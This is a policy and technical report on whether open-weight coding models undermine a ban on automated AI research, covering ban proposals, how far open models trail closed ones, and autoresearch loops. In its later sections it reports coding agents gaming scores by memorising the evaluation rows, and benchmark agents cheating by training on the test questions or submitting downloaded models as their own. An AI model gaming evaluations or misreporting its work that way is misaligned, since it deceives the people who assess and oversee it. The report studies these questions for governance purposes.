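# Open-weight coding models as a route around a ban on automated AI research

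## Bans on automated AI research and what open-weight models are

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI. The systems propose ideas, write code, run experiments and judge the results, with little human help. During 2026 a growing number of people, many of them employees of the companies that do this work, argued that governments may need a way to slow it down while leaving most other uses of AI alone. The obvious targets are frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models are among the most capable of the day.

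Open-weight models complicate a ban on automated AI research. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and many of the best ones for programming come from Chinese companies. A government can order a frontier lab to stop using AI for AI research, but it has much less control over people abroad, or individuals working privately, who already have a copy of a good coding model. If such people could build automated research systems of their own, restricting the frontier labs might do little more than change who automates AI research first.

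### One tool for two jobs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it useful for programming, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. The resulting coding agent can read and edit files, run commands and see the output. It changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again until the tests pass or its budget runs out.

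An agent running this loop is doing AI research when the files hold code that trains a neural network, the command launches a training run, and the number that comes back is the new network's score on a benchmark. With chips to run both the agent and its experiments, this becomes an automated research pipeline: a model, a harness, a way of scoring results and the hardware, working as a loop.

The frontier labs already use their general products this way. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives two examples from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped optimise the cluster of graphics cards it runs on, and one of its changes sped up text generation by more than 20%. Anthropic built an agent on its Claude model to study a technique for supervising stronger future models. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic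 produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, the coding agent it also sells.

A ban therefore has to restrict a use rather than a tool, and that use comes in degrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the range. At the mundane end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the far end, a future model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, with no human intervening or understanding what was going on. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. Any ban has to draw a line between those two ends, and the same coding agent will be used on both sides of it.

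Research takes more than coding, though. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, divides the necessary skills into software engineering and research taste, which is the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret their results. IFP finds clear evidence that AI is improving rapidly at engineering, but weaker evidence for taste. The distinction matters for open-weight models because being a good coding agent depends mostly on engineering skill.

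### Downloaded and hosted models

Training a model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The trained weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, which engineers call inference.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights file, and users send requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can log it, have the model refuse certain kinds of work, or close the customer's account. It can also turn the model off. Fortune (2026) reports that access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, stopped entirely for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls. Officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to postpone its general release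 and offer it in tiers with limited access.

None of those controls exists for a downloaded copy. The user can run it on a machine with no network connection, where nobody sees the requests. If the developer trained the model to refuse some tasks, the user can train it further until it stops refusing. Amodei said in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to open-weight models, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after their release.

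Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, which can log and refuse requests just as OpenAI can. But users can avoid those controls by running the models themselves, which matters for a ban. A downloaded model doesn't improve unless someone trains it further, and developers usually publish the weights without the training data or the full recipe, so building the next model is harder than running the current one. A ban that also stopped new releases would therefore leave outsiders with at least the best model published before it began, which may be quite capable.

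The capability of open-weight models became a political question in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to US frontier performance. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its debut set off an industry campaign. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight AI. The capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it, is now a matter of months.

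### Four proposals for slowing automated research

The people who want restraint expect full automation soon, and fear that AI would then improve faster than anyone could check it. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. It also cites a simple forecasting model from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI takes over more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In August 2026 the evidence that automation was already speeding up AI progress was mixed, and IFP noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. The evidence grew stronger in November, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

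Of the four best-known proposals, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has the most signatories and the least detail. The signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for a ban or an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who endorsed the letter, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the request is to prepare mechanisms for later coordination. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines. SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 names on 28 July, the day the letter came out, and Willison recorded 1,324 on 2 August, the latest exact figure. In an early tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, nearly 10% of Anthropic's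 staff had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and about 2% at Google and its DeepMind unit.

The letter is not binding. OpenAI endorsed it within days of signing the industry letter defending open weights. The two positions are compatible in principle, but they are in tension if open-weight models let outsiders avoid any pacing.

IFP tried to define "pacing" through an "if-then" structure. Analysts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives, presumably from the government, would push it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving existing AI to more people, building applications on it, or doing research that makes models safer and society more resilient. IFP leaves the thresholds for later. Its 23 recommendations are preparatory and include disclosure rules, a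 budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and work on technology for verifying what data centres are doing.

IFP addresses US policymakers, so the restraint would apply to US companies. To keep foreign developers behind, it recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better intelligence on their progress, and action against distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

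*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, is a year-by-year scenario of what might happen if the United States made only good decisions. A contributor outlines it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of top human geniuses and use those models to work on making stronger ones safe. Other countries join later, with little say but a share of the benefits.

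The strictest of the four is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the US and China, aiming for worldwide membership, would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People could keep using today's AI. The halt might last decades. It would cover dangerous research whether a person or a machine does it, so it is much broader than a ban on automated research. One of its aims is to stop progress before AI can automate the research.

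### What is in force

No ban on automated AI research is in force anywhere, and the United States and China have not agreed to one. The most concrete step between the two governments is a White House effort, dating from a Chinese state visit in September, to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this effort in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On 1 December, Lifland of the AI Futures Project was still describing a slowdown deal with China as something to start negotiating.

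The closest thing to a working restriction is voluntary and covers only Anthropic, which said on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that safety and security work can use the model immediately, and that Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. Amodei wants a law with a longer wait, 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's central estimate is that even this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though the range of outcomes is wide. The estimate assumes that the rule would cover every incremental improvement from January 2027. If the wait stayed at 14 days, the estimated delay would be about two weeks.

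The two men also disagree about whether to stop AI development altogether. Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

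### Whom a ban would bind

These plans differ in how much they restrict, but for open-weight models the more important difference is who has to obey. There are roughly three scopes:

- A frontier-only ban binds named frontier labs and nobody else.
- A developer-wide ban binds every AI developer in the states that sign, including start-ups, universities and the companies that publish open-weight models.
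- A chip-backed ban binds every developer and also puts the chips under control, so that inspectors have something physical to look for when a developer hides or lies.

Most proposals for near-term law would cover only frontier AI developers. According to Parekh, Amodei's outline of legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), an earlier paper on minimum safeguards, also addresses its recommendations to frontier developers. There are decent reasons to limit rules to these labs. They are few and easy to find, they have the most advanced models, and a rule that covers only them doesn't burden the rest of the industry.

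Plan A and the draft by Scher and colleagues both propose chip-backed bans. A developer-wide ban has fewer advocates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes that frontier companies across the democracies coordinate on limits, which excludes smaller developers and all of China. He leaves coordination with authoritarian governments for a separate step, "to the extent this is possible". In his July statement for Anthropic, he comes closer to a developer-wide ban by calling for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and he concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective. However, he is proposing there to test models before release rather than to limit research.

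### The argument against a frontier-only ban

The worry about open-weight models is easier to examine as a chain of premises:

1. Outsiders can get the weights of capable models.
2. Those models can do AI research.
3. Outsiders have enough computing power for that research.
4. Their progress would continue without the frontier labs.
5. That progress would defeat the ban's purpose.

Hence a frontier-only ban fails, and governments must either broaden it or drop it.

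Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, since the files are already on the internet. Premise 2 is harder, because a model can be very good at writing code to a specification and still be poor at deciding what is worth trying. Premise 3 covers two costs that people often confuse: the chips that run the agent, and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test the agent's ideas. An outsider who downloads the weights avoids the cost of training the agent but still has to pay for the experiments.

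Premise 4 depends on how much of the open-weight developers' progress comes from the labs they are trying to catch up with. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in the claim, argues in the Anthropic statement that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. If he is right, a slowdown at the frontier would also slow the open-weight developers, at least for a while.

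Premise 5 is easy to overlook but important, because whether leakage defeats a ban depends on what the ban was for. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and Scher and colleagues think it may take decades. If outsiders reached the frontier three years into a ban, the plans of Lifland and of Scher and colleagues would fail, but Amodei would already have had his two years. So "broaden it or drop it" doesn't follow from the first four premises alone, because someone who only wanted a delay could accept them and still support a frontier-only ban.

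Scher and colleagues make a version of the argument that hardly depends on open weights. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The outsiders in these scenarios are rival companies with their own models and data centres. The argument from open weights also includes people who could never have trained a frontier model themselves.

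### Three kinds of outside actor

An outside actor is a state, company, group or person whom the agreement does not bind, or who breaks it. The argument holds only if at least one such actor satisfies every premise, and which premises are hard to satisfy depends on the actor.

A covert state project has money, expert staff and government protection, but it would struggle to get enough chips and hide them. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and Astral Codex Ten relays its calculation that a state using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration in AI capability. Under a frontier-only ban, nobody would be counting chips, so the project would not face that constraint. It would also have little need for published weights, since the state could train a model in secret or take one from a domestic company. Amodei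 says in the Anthropic statement that whether anyone releases the weights is irrelevant to the threat from authoritarian governments.

Established developers are companies that already train large models but aren't named in the ban. DeepSeek and Alibaba would be examples if the ban covered only American labs. They have chips, engineers and experience, and under a frontier-only ban they could continue automated AI research openly. They also supply many of the open weights that other outsiders use. A developer-wide ban would cover them if their government signed it.

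Small groups include start-ups, university laboratories, criminal gangs and enthusiasts with a rack of graphics cards. They depend on open weights because they could not build a comparable model on their own. They also have the least computing power for experiments, so premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument in their case. Their lack of computing power could come to matter less. The Astral Codex Ten essay warns that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, even a chip-backed agreement between states that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

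## How far open-weight coding models trail the best closed ones

Premise 1 is that outsiders can get the weights of capable models. The weights are public, so the premise depends on how capable the models are. By most estimates, the best downloadable model is three to seven months behind the best closed model that customers can buy. The estimates differ because they are based on different tests, and none includes models that frontier labs have not released.

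### The leading open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the leader in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It builds on Kimi K3, released in July. According to *Kimi K3*, an Interconnects essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only a fraction of them at a time, activating 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, for each piece of text.

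K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a text-predicting network to carry out tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Moonshot began selling access on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the licence as open.

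Z.ai, another Chinese company, published GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions. GLM-5.3 followed in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical briefing, quotes Z.ai's statement that the new version uses the same base model and that all the improvement came from post-training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro dates from 24 April.

Alibaba's Qwen line is only partly open. Anyone can download the Qwen3 family of April 2025, which includes a model with 235 billion parameters. But Interconnects notes that Alibaba has historically sold its largest models, including Qwen 3.7 Max, only through its cloud service. In July the company promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. *Open Language Models*, an October lecture (Lambert, 2026), doesn't include Qwen 3.8 in its timeline of key open-weight releases.

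American companies have recently become more active in releasing open-weight models. Amazon released Ergo, which has about a trillion parameters, on 1 December. According to *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), it is the best American open-weight model in some time, and it comes with a revenue-sharing licence and an acceptable-use policy. It took the American lead from Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines announced on 5 November. Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, came out around the same time as Kimi K3 but was much less capable.

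Licence terms matter a lot to a business that wants to build a product on one of these models, but much less to a group trying to evade a ban. A group willing to break an international agreement will presumably also break Amazon's acceptable-use policy.

### How to calculate a lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between their releases. If an open model with score *s* comes out on date *t*, and the public could first use a closed model scoring at least *s* on date *C(s)*, the lag at release is *t − C(s)*.

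*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first closed model at that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. Ergo, the best American open model, scores 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, so Ergo was about six months behind.

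The lag therefore grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open model, and then it drops, so an estimate depends on when it is made. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the best of them, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). GLM-5.3 came out in August, when the lag was only four to five months.

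Analysts also differ on which closed model to measure the lag from. Raschka uses the first one that was at least as good as the open model, while Lambert uses the last frontier model that the open one has surpassed. For GLM-5.3, Raschka's rule gives April and Lambert's gives March. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if closed developers had gone half a year without a release.

### What the estimates measured

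Several other groups have also estimated the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can handle. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that group's estimates over time.

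| Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best Chinese open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short and long hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Lambert's judgement after Kimi K3's launch | 3–5 months |
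| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some of this spread comes from comparing different open models, but a lot of it remains when the model stays the same. GLM-5.2, for example, is anywhere from three to seven months behind, depending on the tasks it is given. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.4. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On AISI's hacking tasks, the lag is four months for short tasks and almost seven for long ones.

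The skills most relevant to a ban on automated AI research are coding and the ability to work alone for a long time. On coding, the gap looks small. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro, but independent evidence also suggests a small gap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 on its general index at launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (both 53) and behind only Opus 5.5 (58).

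Open models look weakest at hacking, but that may be a poor guide to how far they trail in other skills. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a joint British and American test, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. On Raschka's general index, the same model was only 95 days behind at release. Some of the hacking gap may be deliberate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that on three simulated networks K3.1 Pro was level with an Anthropic model from June, which implies a lag of about five months.

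### Time horizons

METR, the evaluator whose forecasting model IFP cites, more directly measures models' ability to work alone. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. These figures imply that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open ones can. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model of the same date would have a horizon of about seven hours.

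The 4.4-month figure is rough. Mozilla's fit also has open models' horizons doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which seems more like a sign that the trend lines are unreliable than a forecast.

The formula is still useful because it shows that a constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability. If the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic halved the doubling time for closed models, to 2.75 months, the same 4.4-month lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could.

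Analysts also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag falling from nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 came out, to between 2 and 3.5 months. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the 17-benchmark analysis found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek R1. The lag has clearly fallen since late 2024, but there is much less evidence of a steady decline since R1.

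### Why the lag can mislead

Open models trail closed ones by roughly twice as long on private benchmarks as on well-known public ones. A natural explanation is that developers tune models to the public benchmarks, deliberately or by training on data that happens to resemble the questions, which is much harder when the questions are private. However, the private tests may just cover skills at which open models are worse.

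Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Kimi K3 was tuned to benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, he describes the model as brittle and suggests that open-weight models often generalise less well than their scores imply. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and Lambert warns in the Interconnects essay that many people who shape this debate have an incentive to play down open models. But the private benchmark results also support Clark's suspicion.

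The gap also widens on long tasks. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about as far along as the older Opus 4.5. This matters for research because an agent may have to keep a project going for days. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks because it has fewer such networks, and it can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, which included research design.

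Some estimates may be too pessimistic about open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and says it probably underestimates them slightly. It also compared models at equal numbers of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, but an outsider would care more about cost. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI puts the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one attempt with Claude costs as much as about 45 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts help when a script can check which one worked, as it often can in coding, but they don't help on a task that the model can't do at all.

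### Models the public never sees

All of these lags start from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lab can use a new model for its own research while still testing it for safety and preparing to sell it. A frontier-only ban mainly targets that internal research, so the relevant lag is the public one plus the time the lab was using the model before release.

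Labs rarely announce when they first used a model internally, so the size of their head start is uncertain. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to everyone on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart, so Google had the model at least 13 days before the public did. Government reviews can add to the delay, as when OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6. Clark describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for labs to share models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. If labs could use the models internally during that time, the review would lengthen their head start.

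Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait reduces the head start. The longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require might cancel most of it, if a lab could release the model to the public during the wait.

### From a lag to a date

Suppose a frontier lab first has a model that can automate AI research in January 2028 and releases it to the public in March. If open-weight models lag public releases by three months, an equivalent open-weight model would be available in June 2028. With a seven-month lag, it would be available in October, and with the eight-to-ten-month lag measured on private benchmarks, between November 2028 and January 2029. That would be five to twelve months after the lab first had its model. These dates assume that the lab releases its model after two months and that open models trail on research by about as much as they trail on these tests.

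Under a ban, the lab might never build or release that model, so outsiders might have nothing to match. The lag can still show where they would start. If a ban had begun in early December 2026, outsiders would have had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good as the best closed model the public could use at the start of September. If open-weight developers kept up their pace without new frontier models to learn from, then at recent lags a downloadable model could match Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on Raschka's index, by about the middle of 2027.

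## Whether a coding model can be turned into an automated researcher

Premise 2 is that open-weight models can do AI research. The best of them are only a few months behind the frontier at programming, but research also takes taste. A coding model will make the most progress on problems that need little taste, and people disagree about how much of AI research consists of such problems.

### The research loop

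A good small example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released in early 2026. It puts a coding agent to work on the script that trains a small language model, using a single graphics card. The agent repeats six steps:

1. Propose a change, such as a wider network or a different learning rate. This takes research taste.
2. Write the code by editing the training script. This is engineering.
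3. Run the experiment, which means training the model for exactly five minutes. This is also engineering, since the agent has to fix anything that crashes.
4. Score the result with a script that tests the new model on text it hasn't seen. The agent needs no skill here, although whoever chose the score needed taste.
5. Keep the change if the score improved, and undo it otherwise. The agent only has to follow a rule.
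6. Start again from the best version so far. The agent needs a good record of what it has already tried, and some taste to learn from it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loop's success to its score, a single number that either improved or didn't. The fixed training time also helps, because a slow design gets no more time than a fast one. Garry's List puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

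The score is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the unseen text. It equals *L* / (*B* × ln 2), where *L* is the model's total prediction error on that text in nats and *B* is the text's length in bytes. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes the comparison fair between models that split text differently.

*AutoScientists* (2026) records a team of Claude Sonnet agents doing this task on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one of their changes shows how the steps fit together. The agents first ran the script unchanged. Its score of 0.99476 gave them a baseline and helped them estimate how much scores vary by luck. Later, an agent proposed widening the network's internal vectors from 512 numbers to 768, which took the model from 50 million parameters to 94 million. This could have made the score worse, because a bigger network learns more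 from each piece of text but gets through less text in five minutes. The code change was trivial and only raised one setting from 64 to 96. The new model scored 0.98214, which beat the previous best by 0.00359, so the agents kept the change.

Widening the network also raised a multiplier on the learning rate from 0.78 to 1.0, so the gain could have come from the extra size, the higher learning rate or both. A careful researcher would find out by training the narrow network at the new rate and the wide one at the old rate. The rule lets the loop keep the improvement without these tests, but their results would help in choosing what to try next.

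Karpathy let his own agent run for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, and that applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model sped up its training by 11%. A success rate of one in 35 hardly matters when a failed experiment takes five minutes on one chip, because an agent that can try hundreds of ideas doesn't need to be very good at picking them. This approach stops working as experiments take more time and compute.

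### Where the simple loop gets stuck

The keep-or-discard rule is convenient but short-sighted. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar loop and notes that the rule forces the agent into greedy hill-climbing, in which every change has to improve the score immediately, even when a worse score now could lead to a better design later. The rule also influenced which ideas the agent proposed.

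*Large Discovery Models* (2026) tested how far a language model could take autoresearch by reflecting on its own logs. Over 875 experiments, the model made several real changes of direction, such as adding a sparse-memory mechanism, then levelled off at about 0.956 bits per byte. A version that also used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses past results to predict which candidates are worth testing, improved this to 0.934. Anyone can add Bayesian optimisation to a harness, so an outsider can make up for some of a model's poor judgement without a better model.

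Agents sometimes game the score instead of improving the product. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) put two frontier agents in the same loop, working on Quran recitation data. One kept its solutions general even when this worsened its score, while the other drove the score as low as it could (lower was better), partly by memorising the rows used for scoring. Each agent behaved the same way in every run. Still, in one-hour unattended runs, the agents beat months of hand engineering, and the best result did about ten times better than the existing software on data the agents hadn't seen. The developers now use it in their product. Testing on hidden data can expose gaming of the score, and outsiders can easily do it too.

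Some agents can do more than follow the simple loop. *Athanor* (2026) records a run in which an agent was training a language model by reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers. Twelve hours in, the agent compared the model's test answers from before training with those after 25 steps. The model got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the likeliest next word, but not when it chose with some randomness. Training had used only answers generated with randomness, so it had never corrected the fault. The agent read the training software's code and wrote a replacement for part of it, so that some training answers would use the likeliest word each time. Writing the replacement was engineering, but finding the fault took research taste.

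### Experiments with open-weight models

Most well-known demonstrations used closed models. The clearest exception is *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which used only OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Earlier systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve ask a model for many solutions and build on the best ones without changing the model. The paper's method, TTT-Discover, also trains the model during the search, rewarding it for attempts that score well. The aim is to find one excellent solution, so it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else.

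The tasks included mathematical problems and GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's arithmetic. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars, and the previous best results had required closed frontier models. Faster kernels directly help AI developers by letting the same chips run more experiments. The mathematical problems are relevant mainly as evidence that the method works. Because the method changes the model's weights, an outsider can apply it freely to a downloaded model, but can apply it to a closed one only if the provider allows it.

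TTT-Discover relies on thousands of attempts. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes one version of the search. In each round, the software picks eight earlier solutions and the model writes 64 variations on each, making 512 programs. A run of 25,600 attempts therefore takes 50 rounds. If such a run costs around $300, each attempt costs a little over a cent.

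A model may even be able to learn from the search which ideas to try. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) divides the work between a small model with 8 billion parameters, which suggests changes, and gpt-oss-120b, which writes the code. On a problem about polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, training only the small model gave a score of 83.19. Training the large one gave 83.72 but cost more than twice as much. This is a very limited kind of taste, because the small model learns what works on a single problem, and only because a program can score every attempt.

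PostTrainBench is much closer to what AI companies do. An agent receives a base model, which can only continue text, and has to turn it into one that does well on a particular test. It gets ten hours on one H100 and must find the data, choose a training method and run the training itself. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that the best agent in March averaged 23.2%, while the versions trained by the base models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own.

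By November, at least one open-weight model was competitive on the benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports how well several agents trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The base model averaged 4.5% before further training.

| Test | Kimi K3 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Alibaba's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 18.9 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 28.5 | 37.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
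| BFCL (calling other software) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 16.1 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.4 | 51.5 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 34.9 | 32.6 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.9 | 29.0 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Weighted average | 30.3 | 30.8 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

Kimi K3 almost tied with Opus 4.8 overall and beat both closed models on four of the seven tests. Its overall score was lowered by a zero on BFCL, where the base model also scored zero. BFCL requires correctly formatted requests to other programs, so a formatting mistake could explain the result. A human would probably have noticed and fixed such a mistake.

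The comparison with Alibaba is a bit misleading in both directions. Alibaba's engineers weren't limited to ten hours on one chip, so it isn't surprising that they did better. But they had to produce one model that was good at everything, whereas the agents could tune a separate model for each test.

Kimi K3 did this using Claude Code, a general-purpose harness. Developers have since built specialised harnesses. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) credits several of them with raising PostTrainBench scores. DataMaster, for example, organises attempts at improving the training data into a tree and records what worked. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks for training the model itself to do post-training, and *TrainExplorer* runs its own harness on the open-weight GLM-5.2. An outsider willing to do some of this work could probably beat Kimi K3's 30.3%.

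Open models also look strong at writing kernels. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 places Kimi K3 at the frontier on KernelBench, which tests this skill. The blogger also points out that faster code helps research as well as products, because developers have to check every new design with a series of experiments.

### Choosing the experiments

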